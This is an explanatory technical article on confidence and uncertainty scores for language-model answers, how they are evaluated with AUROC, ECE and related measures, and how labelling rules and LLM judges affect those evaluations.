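# Uncertainty signals for scoring generated answers, and their conformal calibration

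## What a score for a generated answer is, and how it is judged

A large language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, picking each from a probability distribution over possible next tokens. It nearly always answers a factual question, and its wrong answers tend to read as smoothly as its right ones. Confidence estimation gives each answer a numerical score so that a person or program can decide whether to use, check or discard it. The score has to come from the model's behaviour because the right answer isn't available when the model is used.

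The task starts with a question x and a generated answer y. For old questions, a dataset also records a reference answer, which counts as correct. The match label is 1 if y agrees with the reference answer and 0 if it does not. A string comparison, a similarity threshold or a second model acting as judge decides whether they agree. A new question has no reference answer and therefore no label, so the score is used in place of the label. A signal is any number that can be computed without the reference answer and should predict the label. In *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, a survey of 159 papers, Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026) explain that the label is needed because uncertainty has no ground truth, so an uncertainty score can only be tested against something that does.

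The question "In what country is Normandy located?" has the reference answer France. Suppose a model, sampled five times, answers France three times, Denmark once and Norway once. How much should we trust the answer "France"?

One way to estimate whether an answer is right is to ask the model, which is called self-evaluation. The model can state a figure, such as "95% sure", which researchers call verbalized confidence. Alternatively, one can show the model its proposed answer, ask whether it is true, and read off the probability of the token "True", known as P(True). Self-evaluation often takes only one extra call. However, Wang and Zhang (2026) warn in *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* that a stated figure may reflect a style of talking the model picked up in training and have little to do with how likely the answer is to be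 right.

Another way, called input sensitivity, is to reword the question without changing its meaning, for instance to "Normandy belongs to which country?", and check whether the answer is still France. According to *Inv-Entropy* (2025), an ideal model would respond alike to equivalent inputs, so any change in the answers is a departure from that ideal. Besides rewording the question, *SPUQ* (2024) alters the system message (the standing instructions that precede the user's question) and the randomness of sampling.

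Output agreement compares repeated answers to the same wording of the question. Here three in five sampled answers are France, which is some support but not much. Agreement can't reveal an error that the model makes consistently. In *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs*, Taparia, Senanayake and colleagues (2026) asked Google's Gemma 3 27B for Walter Matthau's first film. The model kept answering "The Gangster", where the reference answer is "The Kentuckian", so resampling would not have exposed the error.

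### Uncertainty about a question, confidence in an answer

Five samples for Normandy could yield one number for the question or a separate number for each answer. In *Generating with Confidence*, Lin, Trivedi and Sun (2023) distinguish uncertainty, U(x), which depends only on the question and grows as the possible answers spread out, from confidence, C(x,y), which belongs to a particular answer. In their example, a model's prediction for a quantity follows a normal distribution with mean 10 and standard deviation 2. The variance, 4, is an uncertainty and is the same whatever value is predicted. The negative distance from the mean in standard deviations is a confidence, which is 0 for a prediction of 10 and −3 for 16.

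For the Normandy question, a crude U(x) is the number of different answers, which is three. A crude C(x,y) is an answer's share of the samples, which is 0.6 for France and 0.2 each for Denmark and Norway. U(x) is the same whether the system shows its user Denmark or France, so it gives no extra warning about Denmark.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) show in *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* that treating uncertainty and confidence as opposites, as people often do, amounts to defining a question's uncertainty by the confidence of its best answer. But a system that samples does not always return its best answer. If nineteen of twenty sampled answers are France and the user receives the other one, uncertainty about the question is low, and so is confidence in the answer. When Lin and colleagues used their measures to predict whether individual answers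 were right, scoring each answer separately typically improved the predictions, which a question-level measure cannot do. The distinction matters less for a system that always returns the majority answer.

Papers also use "input uncertainty" to mean different things. *Conformal Alignment* (Gui, Jin and Ren, 2024) uses it for quantities computed from how similar 20 answers to the same question are to one another. Taparia and colleagues use it for the spread of answers across five paraphrases. Liu and colleagues use it for the ambiguity of the prompt, which the methods they list probe by altering the prompt. These measurements can perform differently. On trivia questions, Taparia and colleagues found that the spread across paraphrases predicted errors better than the spread across repeated samples for Gemma 3 27B, and slightly worse for Meta's Llama 3 8B. Below, *output agreement* means agreement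 among repeated answers to one wording, and *input sensitivity* means how much answers change when the wording or context changes.

### Access, temperature and comparing meanings

The available signals depend on what the model's owner exposes. With only text (black-box access), a researcher can collect verbalized confidence, reword questions and compare samples. P(True) uses token probabilities, which Liang and colleagues class as gray-box access. White-box access adds the internal states, the vectors that the network computes while producing each token, and lets a researcher train a small classifier on them. Lin and colleagues, like Wang and Zhang, use only two classes and count token probabilities as white-box, so the same method can have different labels in different papers. Lin and colleagues also note that one could estimate P(True) from text alone, at added expense, by asking the true-or-false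 question many times and counting the answers.

Internal states might help when a model's samples agree on a wrong answer. Liang and colleagues show a mathematics question on which this happened with Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, while its internal state lay near a direction that they associate with uncertainty. This is weak evidence because it is one example from one small model.

Sampling uses a setting called temperature, T. Before choosing a token, the model computes a raw number zᵢ, called a logit, for each candidate i. The probability of candidate i is exp(zᵢ/T) divided by the sum of exp(zⱼ/T) over all candidates j. If each country is a single token and the probabilities at T = 1 are 0.6 for France and 0.2 each for Denmark and Norway, then the probability of France rises to 0.82 at T = 0.5 and drops to 0.46 at T = 2. As T approaches 0, the model always picks the most likely token,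 which is called greedy decoding, and all five samples are France.

Agreement between sampled answers depends partly on the sampling temperature. Lin and colleagues point out that every method that compares samples degenerates at temperature 0. Wang and Zhang measure agreement across five answers sampled at temperature 1.0. For methods that score a separately generated answer, they generate that answer at temperature 0.1, so it may not be among the five samples.

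Comparing samples also requires a way to tell that "France" and "It is in France" are the same answer. The usual tool is a natural language inference (NLI) model, a classifier that takes two passages and gives the probabilities that the first entails the second, contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). Entailment can hold in only one direction. For example, "Normandy is in northern France" entails "Normandy is in France", but not the other way round. A common rule therefore treats two answers as equivalent only if each entails the other. An NLI model does not need the facts required to answer the question, so it can be far smaller than the model under test. It uses only the text of the answers, so it also works with black-box access.

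### Judging the order of the scores

Suppose we have one answer to each of five questions and score each one by the share of five samples that give that answer. The table lists the answers from highest to lowest score. In each row, the last three columns show the results of keeping that row's answer and all those above it, and rejecting the rest.

| Question | Score | Match label | Coverage | Accuracy | Risk |
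|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 1 | 20% | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| B | 0.8 | 0 | 40% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Normandy (France) | 0.6 | 1 | 60% | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| D | 0.4 | 1 | 80% | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| E | 0.2 | 0 | 100% | 0.60 | 0.40 |

The most common measure in this literature is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen matching answer scores higher than a randomly chosen non-matching one, with ties counting half. The three matching answers (A, Normandy and D) and two non-matching answers (B and E) make six pairs. A scores higher than both B and E, while Normandy and D each score higher than only E. The matching answer therefore scores higher in four of the six pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.67. A perfect ordering gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5.

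The accuracy-rejection curve plots accuracy among the kept answers as more of the low-scoring ones are rejected. The area under it, AUARC, is roughly the average of the accuracy column, here 0.70. A random order would average 0.60, the plain accuracy, and a perfect order 0.87. The risk-coverage curve shows the same information as error instead of accuracy. It plots risk, the share of kept answers that are wrong, against coverage, the share of answers kept, and a lower area under the curve (0.30 here) is better. Neither curve has to be smooth or move in only one direction. In the table, accuracy falls from 0.75 to 0.50 as rejection gets stricter, because the wrong answer to B is ranked near the top.

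These curves are closer to what a user cares about than AUROC is. For Meta's LLaMA-13B on the trivia dataset TriviaQA, Lin and colleagues estimated that keeping the better-scored half of the questions would raise accuracy from 62% to about 90%. The score they used here, the average pairwise disagreement among 20 samples, had an AUARC of 85.3 out of 100. Random rejection got 61.2 and perfect rejection 87.0, so the score achieved over nine tenths of the possible improvement over random rejection.

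But an AUARC means little without the values for random and perfect rejection. In the same experiments, random rejection of GPT-3.5's answers got 87.4, more than perfect rejection could get from LLaMA's, because GPT-3.5 was right more often. Differences in AUARC between models therefore mostly reflect the models' accuracy rather than the quality of the uncertainty scores.

AUROC and AUARC can rank two scores differently. *LProp* (2026) attributes this to AUROC summarizing pairs of answers and AUARC summarizing successive kept subsets. In the table, swapping A and B at the top of the ranking puts a wrong answer first and lowers AUROC from 0.67 to 0.50. Swapping D and E at the bottom lowers AUROC by the same amount. AUARC falls by 0.20 with the first swap but only 0.05 with the second. The mistake at the top is worse for someone who plans to keep only a few answers, and AUROC does not reflect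 that difference.

### Judging their values

Nothing above depends on the scores being probabilities, so halving every score in the table would change none of it. But if a system displays "0.8" next to an answer, readers will expect about four in five such answers to be right, and a score that meets this expectation is called calibrated.

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far the scores are from being calibrated. The answers are sorted into bins by score, and ECE is the average gap between a bin's average score and its accuracy, weighted by the number of answers in each bin. With two bins split at 0.5, the upper bin contains A, B and Normandy, with an average score of 0.80 and an accuracy of 0.67. The lower bin contains D and E, with an average score of 0.30 and an accuracy of 0.50. The gaps are 0.13 and 0.20, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.13 + 0.4 × 0.20 = 0.16.

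The choice of two bins is arbitrary, and it affects the ECE. With a single bin, the average score and the accuracy are both 0.60, so the ECE is zero. With five bins, one per answer, the ECE is 0.40. Using only five answers exaggerates the effect, but an ECE reported without its binning is incomplete. Wang and Zhang use ten bins for 500 questions. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) defines both ECE and adaptive calibration error, which moves the bin edges so that each bin holds the same number of answers.

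The Brier score is the average squared difference between score and match label, computed without bins. Lower is better. The five squared differences are 0, 0.64, 0.16, 0.36 and 0.04, which average 0.24. More than half of the total comes from B, the confident error.

Suppose every answer instead gets a score of 0.6, the average accuracy. All five answers fall into one bin, where the average score equals the accuracy, so the ECE is zero. Every pair is a tie, so the AUROC is 0.5. The constant score matches the accuracy of the batch but doesn't help choose among its answers. Liang and colleagues make the same point about constant scores in general, that they give perfect calibration error but no useful ranking. The Brier score is 0.24, the same as for the shares in the table. The shares contain real information about which answers are right, but their poor calibration cancels all of the benefit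 to their Brier score.

The opposite failure is common in practice. Wang and Zhang had a small model, Qwen3-4B, reason through questions from the HotpotQA dataset, which require combining several facts, and then state its confidence. It answered 26% of them correctly. Its stated confidence had a respectable AUROC of 0.73 but a very poor ECE of 0.64, so it was somewhat useful for ranking the answers but useless as a probability.

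Improving a score's calibration can leave its ranking of answers unchanged. *Pinocchio* (2026) trains a separate model to score answers and tests temperature scaling on it, dividing the model's logits by a constant. This temperature is unrelated to the one used to sample the answers. ECE fell from 0.023 to 0.019 and AUROC did not change, as expected, because temperature scaling preserves the order of the scores.

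A method's rank can therefore depend on the measure. Among the eleven sampling-based methods that Wang and Zhang compared on open-ended questions, Inv-Entropy had the lowest average AUROC, 0.756, but the best average ECE, 0.120. SelfCheckGPT, which checks an answer for contradictions with the other samples, had the highest AUROC, 0.783, with an ECE of 0.151. The ECE figures are only a rough guide, because many of these methods do not produce numbers between 0 and 1 that are meant as probabilities, and the result depends partly on the conversion method. For this reason, Wang and Zhang rely mainly on AUROC for this group.

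Of the 159 papers that Liang and colleagues surveyed, 146 test their scores against correctness, and 81 of those report only ranking measures. The literature therefore has more evidence on how well scores rank answers than on how well they estimate the probability that an answer is correct. Ranking is enough for some uses. For example, Gui and colleagues' rule for accepting answers at a stated error rate only compares a new answer's score with the scores of labelled answers. Its guarantee therefore holds even if the scores are badly calibrated, though it will accept few answers if they are badly ranked.

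## Deciding whether an answer matches the reference

Every measure in the previous section compares a score with the match label, so errors in the labels cause errors in the results. In the table of five questions, the answer to B counted as a confident mistake. Suppose it was right, but the labelling rule missed it because its wording differed from the reference answer. Correcting that one label raises accuracy from 60% to 80% and AUROC from 0.67 to 1.00. The labels are also used to train combined scores and set conformal thresholds, so the conformal guarantees apply to correctness as labelled rather than actual correctness.

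### Comparing words

The simplest rule is exact match, which scores an answer 1 only if it is identical to the reference, usually after lowercasing both and removing punctuation. It takes almost no compute and rarely accepts a wrong answer, but it rejects correct answers that are worded differently, such as "It is in France". Liu, Lin and colleagues (2025) note in *MCQA-Eval* that generated answers rarely match a reference exactly except on simple tasks.

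ROUGE-L gives partial credit based on the longest sequence of words that occurs in the same order in both the generated answer and the reference, with gaps allowed. Precision is the length of that sequence divided by the number of words in the generated answer, and recall is its length divided by the number of words in the reference. The usual score, F1, is the harmonic mean of the two, which equals twice the sequence's length divided by the total number of words in both texts. A common rule counts an answer as a match if F1 is at least 0.3.

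| Reference | Generated answer | Precision | Recall | F1 | Label at 0.3 | Actually right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | Normandy is located in France | 1/5 | 1/1 | 0.33 | 1 | Yes |
| France | Normandy is a region in northern France | 1/7 | 1/1 | 0.25 | 0 | Yes |
| France | Normandy is not in France | 1/5 | 1/1 | 0.33 | 1 | No |
| King Charles III | King Charles II | 2/3 | 2/3 | 0.67 | 1 | No |

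With a one-word reference, an answer of n words that contains it scores 2/(n + 1), so a threshold of 0.3 rejects any such answer longer than five words. Most reference answers had only one or two words in the question-answering datasets examined in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025). Changing the threshold doesn't help, because any value that rejects "King Charles II" also rejects both right answers in the table.

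Researchers have not settled on a similarity threshold for counting an answer as a match. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) lists earlier papers that used values from 0.1 to 1.0. It gives 0.5 as the threshold in the 2023 paper that introduced semantic entropy, while *Position* (Chen, Da and colleagues, 2026) gives 0.3 for the same paper. The choice can change how confidence measures rank. When Liu, Lin and colleagues varied the threshold for LLaMA2-13B's answers on CoQA, a dataset of questions asked in conversation, one measure moved between the top and the bottom of the ranking.

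Using recall alone removes the penalty for length. With a threshold of 1, the answer must contain every word of the reference in order, so both correct answers about Normandy pass and "King Charles II" fails. But "Normandy is not in France" and "Denmark, Norway or France" still pass. Santilli and colleagues warn that a model could exploit this rule by listing several answers.

### Comparing meanings

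An embedding model turns a text into a vector, and the cosine similarity of two vectors (1 if they point the same way) is used to measure how close the texts are in meaning. Each text needs only one pass through a fairly small network, but a general-purpose embedding mostly reflects topic and form. Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026) tested one in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*. Across 1,000 pairs of a correct sentence and its bare reference ("The capital of France is Paris" and "Paris"), the average similarity was 0.362. They then had a model change only the key fact in correct sentences, for instance replacing Charles Darwin with Alfred Wallace as the author of *The Origin of Species*. These contradictory pairs averaged 0.91. After the encoder was trained on right and wrong answers to the same questions, the matching pairs averaged slightly higher than the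 contradictory ones, at 0.574 and 0.45.

A natural language inference model also takes little compute, with two passes per pair if it checks entailment in both directions. On the same correct sentences and bare references, its average score was 0.265. The score may be low because a bare reference such as "Paris" is not a statement, in which case rewriting it as one should help. Requiring entailment in both directions would also reject correct answers that add detail, so for labelling it makes more sense to check only whether the answer entails the reference.

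Entailment alone can miss some matches. *LLM Uncertainty Quantification through Directional Entailment Graph and Claim Level Response Augmentation* (Da, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example question "How many students became heroes?" One answer names three students and another says that three students became heroes, but their similarity is near zero by both entailment and word overlap.

Given the question, the reference and the generated answer, a large language model can judge whether the answer matches the reference. Researchers call this LLM-as-a-judge. Hoche and colleagues tell the judge only to compare the two texts, which is easier than deciding whether the answer is true. The method requires a call to a large model for every answer. Santilli and colleagues used a judge with 72 billion parameters to mark answers from models with about 7 billion. They also tested AlignScore,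 a much smaller model trained to check whether one text is factually consistent with another.

Human marking is the standard for checking these rules, but it is too expensive for tens of thousands of answers. Santilli and colleagues had four people mark each of 450 answers from Qwen2.5-7B. The judge and AlignScore agreed best with the human marks, followed by ROUGE-L recall at a threshold of 1. Most of the other word-overlap and embedding rules agreed poorly, and some agreed no more than chance because their thresholds gave nearly every answer the same label.

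*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) tests two marking rules, ROUGE-L with a threshold of 0.3 and a GPT-4o mini judge, against three human markers on 200 answers from Mistral 7B. Each rule caught 96% of the answers that the humans called wrong, but the humans agreed with only 40% of ROUGE-L's rejections, compared with 74% of the judge's. So both rules erred mainly by rejecting right answers, and ROUGE-L did so far more often. These percentages don't carry over to ordinary data, because the researchers chose the sample to include many answers on which the two rules disagreed.

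### Which answer gets the label

Most uncertainty scores use several sampled answers, but the label applies to a single answer. That answer can be a separate greedy answer, a sample picked at random, or the answer that most samples give. In the Normandy example, the majority answer is France and gets a 1, while a random sample gets a 1 three times in five.

Hoche and colleagues compared labelling the greedy answer with labelling all 20 samples and giving the question the more common label. The second method can differ from labelling the most common answer. If the correct answer is France and five samples are France, France, Denmark, Norway and Sweden, the most common answer is correct, but the majority label is "incorrect" because three of the five samples are wrong. Averaged over 18 combinations of model and dataset, their best method had an AUROC of 0.759 with greedy labels and 0.797 with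 majority labels. Every other method also had a higher AUROC with majority labels, probably because the majority label comes from the same samples as the score.

Replacing each method's comparison tool with their own encoder helped under both kinds of label, so the choice of label did not affect their main conclusion. Still, the labels should be for the same kind of answer the system shows users, whether greedy or randomly sampled. Otherwise the evaluation measures how well the score predicts the correctness of an answer users never see.

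### When label errors favour one method

Bad labels don't necessarily produce a bad ranking. Let A be a method's true AUROC, a the share of answers labelled 1 that are really right, and b the share labelled 0 that are really wrong. Suppose that, among answers with the same true status, the labelling errors have nothing to do with the score. The measured AUROC compares an answer labelled 1 with an answer labelled 0:

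- With probability ab, both labels are right, and the first answer scores higher with probability A.
- With probability (1 − a)(1 − b), both labels are wrong, and the first answer scores higher with probability 1 − A.
- In all other cases, both answers are right or both are wrong, and the order is a coin flip.

Adding these up, as Santilli and colleagues do, and simplifying gives

measured AUROC = 0.5 + (A − 0.5)(a + b − 1).

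If a and b are both 0.9, methods with true AUROCs of 0.80 and 0.75 have measured AUROCs of 0.74 and 0.70. Both values are too low, but the better method still ranks higher. The ranking is preserved whenever a + b is greater than 1, apart from chance variation in a finite sample.

The argument fails if the errors are related to the score. Suppose the Normandy question gets four answers: "France", "Normandy is a region in northern France", "Denmark", and "Normandy is a region in northern Denmark". Suppose also that a confidence score depends only on length, with shorter answers scoring higher. Its true AUROC is 0.5, because the right and wrong answers have the same lengths. With a threshold of 0.3, ROUGE-L marks only "France" as correct. The score ranks "France" above both long answers and ties it with "Denmark", so the measured AUROC is 2.5/3, or 0.83.

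Real uncertainty scores depend on length too. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its token probabilities, so if each token has probability 0.9, a five-token answer has probability 0.59 and a ten-token answer 0.35. Santilli and colleagues tested eight uncertainty methods with seven labelling rules on four models and four datasets, and found that changing only the labelling rule changed the ranking of the methods. Answer length, used alone as a score, was competitive under word-overlap and embedding labels but came last under the model judges.

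The results for Mistral on NQ-Open, a set of real Google queries, show how large the effect can be. *The Illusion of Progress* gives these AUROCs for the same scores under two sets of labels:

| Score | What it measures | ROUGE-L labels | Judge labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| eRank | Effective dimension of the internal states | 0.925 | 0.678 |
| Eigenscore | Spread of the samples' internal states | 0.873 | 0.669 |
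| Perplexity | How improbable the answer's tokens were | 0.852 | 0.584 |
| Semantic entropy | Spread of the samples over different meanings | 0.836 | 0.729 |

Semantic entropy moves from last to first when judge labels replace ROUGE-L. The two top scores under ROUGE-L, eRank and Eigenscore, also had the strongest correlations with length for Mistral, at 0.80 and 0.89. Repeating the sentences in Mistral's answers adds no information, yet four repetitions raised the AUROC under ROUGE-L from 0.852 to 0.964. Length doesn't fully explain the changes, though, because perplexity lost the most and its correlation with length was negative. ROUGE-L doesn't always give higher results, either. For Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA, semantic entropy reached 0.832 with judge labels and 0.769 with ROUGE-L.

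Length can also be related to correctness itself, so a link between length and score is not necessarily bias. In the same paper, wrong answers tended to be longer even when the judge decided which were wrong. The average length of ten samples had a mean AUROC of 0.713 for Mistral when the prompt included example answers, close to semantic entropy's 0.732. In contrast, length came last in Santilli and colleagues' tests, but they asked for one brief sentence, which may have left less variation in length to exploit.

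Researchers who are free to choose the labelling rule can easily make a favourite method look better than it is, deliberately or not. In question-answering experiments by Ielanskyi and colleagues, perplexity placed among the top three methods 12.5% of the time when they averaged over several judges, and 44.4% of the time when they picked whichever labelling rule favoured perplexity most.

The labeling method can affect calibration even more than ranking. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) labels answers to the same 790 questions by word overlap and with a small Llama judge. Word overlap marked 25.9% of answers as correct and 36.5% as ambiguous, while the judge marked 54.6% as correct. The AUROC of one uncertainty score changed only from 0.571 to 0.599. But a system that stated 55% confidence in every answer would look almost perfectly calibrated on average under the judge's labels, and badly overconfident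 under word overlap if ambiguous answers counted as wrong.

### How reliable model judges are

The evidence above favours model judges over word overlap, and on short factual answers with a clear reference, these judges may rarely be wrong. *Beyond "I Don't Know"* (2026) reports a hand check of 100 outputs that found one mismatch between judge and human, on a longer paraphrased answer. This is a small test, because the judge had marked only some of the 100. Liu, Lin and colleagues are less optimistic. They cite earlier work in which automatic labels were sometimes only 85% accurate, and they show judges disagreeing with one another and a GPT judge changing its verdict between calls.

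Judges do worse when the question is less clear-cut. Vasquez Ferrer, Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?*, had seven models decide whether students' science answers met rubric items. Average accuracy was roughly 70% to 78%. When the researchers asked each model five times, all five verdicts agreed in 89.5% of cases, so more than half of the errors must have been unanimous. Repeating the call removes random variation but doesn't correct these errors.

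Numerical ratings are even less reliable. In *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge*, Sheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) built intervals around GPT-4o mini's ratings on a five-point scale. For the coherence of summaries, intervals that contained the human rating 93% of the time were 2.87 points wide on average, which covers most of the scale. Judging whether two short texts give the same answer is much easier, which is a good reason to ask the judge for a yes or no instead of a rating.

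Liu, Lin and colleagues cite evidence that judges favour text from themselves or similar models and sometimes prefer longer responses. Using one model both to label the answers and to supply the uncertainty score is particularly risky, because its blind spots can affect both. Santilli and colleagues warn that this could inflate the score's apparent performance. Hoche and colleagues avoided a related overlap by using Qwen2.5-32B to label their training data and Llama 3.1 70B to label their test data.

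Chen and colleagues go further and say that using one model to check another is circular. I think this is too strong for questions with references, where the judge compares two texts and doesn't need to know the answer. Sudjianto, Zhang and colleagues (2024) object on different grounds in *Human-Calibrated Automated Testing and Validation of Generative Language Models*. They argue that banks need evaluations they can explain to regulators, and they prefer embedding scores adjusted to match human ratings. The adjustment is essential, given how poorly unadjusted embeddings did in Hoche and colleagues' tests.

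Using several judges makes the result depend less on any one of them. Ielanskyi and colleagues compute an AUROC from each judge's labels and average the results. With one judge, the standard deviation of the estimate could reach 0.04, as large as many differences between methods. Four judges roughly halved it, and going beyond about ten calls helped little.

### Wrong and ambiguous references

A perfect comparison still gives the wrong label if the reference is wrong. A dataset compiled before September 2022 would list Elizabeth II as the British monarch, so the now-correct answer "King Charles III" would get a 0. Human markers don't necessarily fix this. Santilli and colleagues told theirs to ignore their own knowledge and judge only whether the two answers were equivalent. That is the right instruction for testing a labelling rule, but it leaves bad references undetected.

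Ielanskyi and colleagues suggest using the entropy of the judges' verdicts, which is highest when the judges split evenly, to find and exclude problematic questions. However, Liu, Lin and colleagues point out that ignoring cases on which judges disagree can bias the selection. If hard questions produce more disagreement, removing them makes the test too easy. It is safer to have people inspect the questions on which judges disagree, correct any wrong references, and report results with and without the ambiguous questions.

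Some questions have no single right label. *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (2026) splits a judge's uncertainty into two parts, one from limited information about what experts would say and one from real disagreement among the experts. More human labeling can reduce only the first part, so sending every uncertain case to a person wastes effort.

Another option is to use tasks that don't need a fuzzy comparison. Ielanskyi and colleagues add programming problems, where running tests shows whether the code works. Liu, Lin and colleagues take multiple-choice questions and score each option as if the model had written it, so the labels come from the dataset. These labels are much cleaner, but the model might never have produced some of the options, so a score that works on them may work less well on the model's own answers.

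### Auditing a labelling rule

Santilli and colleagues recommend checking a judge's labels against those of human graders before using the judge on a new task. The following procedure applies this check to any labelling rule.

1. **Fix the rule.** Record the threshold or the judge's exact version, prompt and temperature, and which answer gets the label.
2. **Draw a random sample of answers**, say 200, from the data on which the rule will be used. Extra cases on which two rules disagree are useful for finding errors, but keep them separate or reweight them when estimating error rates.
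3. **Have at least two people mark each answer independently**, without seeing the automatic label or the confidence score. Give them the question, the reference and the answer, and let them flag a faulty reference or an ambiguous question. Resolve disagreements afterwards, and report how common they were.
4. **Count both kinds of error.** Suppose the rule accepts 120 answers, of which the markers accept 114, and rejects 80, of which the markers accept 16. Then a is 0.95 and b is 0.80. The rule puts accuracy at 60%, while the markers put it at 65%. Raw agreement is 89%, but two markers with these acceptance rates would agree 53% of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa, the share of the possible improvement over chance, is (0.89 − 0.53)/(1 − 0.53), or 0.77.
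5. **Look for a pattern in the errors.** Compare error rates for short and long answers. Then, among the answers that the markers accept, check whether those the rule rejected have lower confidence scores than the rest, and do the same for the answers the markers reject. If 14 of the 16 wrongly rejected answers are long, the rule will favour scores that penalize length.
6. **Recompute each method's AUROC with the human labels.** If the errors are unrelated to the scores, the formula above says that a measured AUROC of 0.75 corresponds to a true value of about 0.83. A clearly different result suggests that they are related. With 200 answers, an AUROC near 0.75 has a 95% margin of about 0.07 either way, so this step catches large distortions but can't settle a close contest.
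7. **Test any repair on new answers.** A threshold or prompt chosen to fit the first sample will look better on that sample than it really is. Repeat the audit when the judge, the dataset or the style of the answers changes.

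## Asking the model to assess its own answer

Researchers can use reliable labels for past answers to test uncertainty signals for new ones, starting with self-evaluation. How well self-evaluation works depends heavily on what the prompt asks for.

### Reading a probability from the tokens

P(True) comes from Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. Suppose the prompt asks whether France is the right answer to the Normandy question, and the model gives "True" a probability of 0.63, "False" 0.27 and all other tokens 0.10. P(True) is then 0.63, or 0.70 after dividing by the combined probability of "True" and "False". The two versions can rank answers differently because the probability given to other tokens varies between questions. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, instead tell the model to reply only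 "yes" or "no" and take the probability of "yes".

Kadavath and colleagues found that P(True) gave encouraging results on a range of tasks. It improved further when the prompt listed many of the model's own samples before the question about one of them. In the Normandy example, the prompt would list France three times, Denmark once and Norway once before the question of whether France is true. The model can then use the competing answers and their frequencies to assess France. *Self-Training Large Language Models with Confident Reasoning* (2025) uses a similar prompt for whole chains of reasoning. The prompt contains four other sampled chains, a warning that they may be right or wrong, and a question about whether the selected chain is correct.

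The version without samples has done less well in later tests. Cao, Kojima and colleagues (2026), in *Clustered Self-Assessment*, tested it on seven open-weight models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Its AUROC ranged from 0.737 to 0.890 on TriviaQA and from 0.609 to 0.799 on Natural Questions (NQ). In nine of the fourteen model-dataset pairs, the probability the model assigned to the answer's tokens ranked the answers better, without requiring a second prompt.

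### Asking for a written figure

With the simplest prompt for verbalized confidence, the model gives some reasoning, an answer and the probability that the answer is right. In other formats, it gives more than one candidate answer, or states its confidence in words instead of numbers. The replies in this table are invented.

| Format | What the model writes | Possible reply | Score for France |
|---|---|---|---|
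| Single figure | An answer and its probability | France: 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Several candidates (TopK) | K answers, each with a probability | France: 0.90, Denmark: 0.25 | 0.90 |
| Distribution (VPD) | Candidates and "None of the above", with probabilities that add up to 1 | France: 0.80, Denmark: 0.10, Norway: 0.04, None of the above: 0.06 | 0.80 |
| Hedging words | An answer and a phrase such as "fairly sure" | I'm fairly sure it is France | 0.75, from a lookup table |

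The probabilities in the TopK reply add up to 1.15, which is impossible if only one country can be right. The format allows this, and Wang and Zhang's example of the format adds up to 1.2. VPD (verbalized probability distribution) requires the probabilities to add up to 1, so the model can raise Denmark's probability only by lowering another. The last option covers the chance that every candidate is wrong.

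Hedging words must first be converted into numbers. People can assign a value to each phrase, a researcher can fit the values to a small labelled set, or a second model can read the phrase in context and estimate a value. Wang and Zhang give the example of mapping "I am not very sure" to 0.3. Using a fixed value for each phrase assumes that the phrase signals the same chance of a correct answer wherever it appears.

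*Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) found that written figures can be better calibrated than token probabilities. Asking ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude for a written figure often halved the ECE on three question-answering datasets. But written figures are coarser, and if a model writes 0.95 after most of its answers, the figures can't be used to rank those answers. Xiao and colleagues used token probabilities for training partly because they make finer distinctions.

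### The formats compared

Wang and Zhang tested the four written formats in a benchmark of 24 black-box methods, using four models (Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-30B, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5-mini) and four datasets. The questions from TriviaQA, HotpotQA and CoQA were open-ended, so GPT-5.1 judged the answers against the references. The TruthfulQA questions were multiple-choice and needed no judge. The benchmark used 500 questions from each dataset for evaluation and another 50 for tuning.

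By default, the model reasoned before answering under every method, to keep accuracy similar. This worked for the written formats, whose average accuracy on open-ended questions stayed between 68.8% and 70.5%, so the differences below mostly reflect the scores rather than the answers.

Wang and Zhang ran each format with a single call and with five samples. For the five samples, they grouped answers with the same meaning, averaged the stated confidence in each group, and returned an answer from the group with the highest average. The table shows means over the twelve combinations of model and open-ended dataset.

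| Format | AUROC, one call | AUROC, five samples | ECE, one call | ECE, five samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single figure | 0.722 | 0.808 | 0.235 | 0.121 |
| Several candidates | 0.746 | 0.820 | 0.210 | 0.119 |
| Distribution | 0.771 | 0.825 | 0.141 | 0.086 |
| Hedging words | 0.698 | 0.790 | 0.254 | 0.146 |

The distribution format had the best averages throughout. With a single call, it ranked answers about as well as the benchmark's eleven sampling-based methods with five samples. With five samples, only SteerConf, which combines stated confidence with agreement, beat it on AUROC, by 0.001.

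Wang and Zhang suggest that writing a distribution makes the model compare alternative answers and lets it divide its confidence among them. The second benefit should be largest on hard questions. On HotpotQA, Qwen3-4B got about a quarter of the answers right with either format, but its ECE was 0.643 with a single confidence figure and 0.198 with a distribution. Qwen3-30B was still overconfident when it wrote a distribution, with an ECE of 0.371 on the same dataset.

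The gain from five samples is harder to interpret. Suppose the model states a confidence of 0.95 for all five Normandy samples. Averaging over each country's own samples gives France, Denmark and Norway 0.95 each. Dividing each country's total by five instead gives France 0.57 and the other two 0.19 each. Wang and Zhang's description fits either calculation, but their explanation of the CoQA results, below, only works if disagreement lowers the score, as it does in the second. In that case, much of the improvement may come from measuring agreement, and the self-assessments themselves may be no better.

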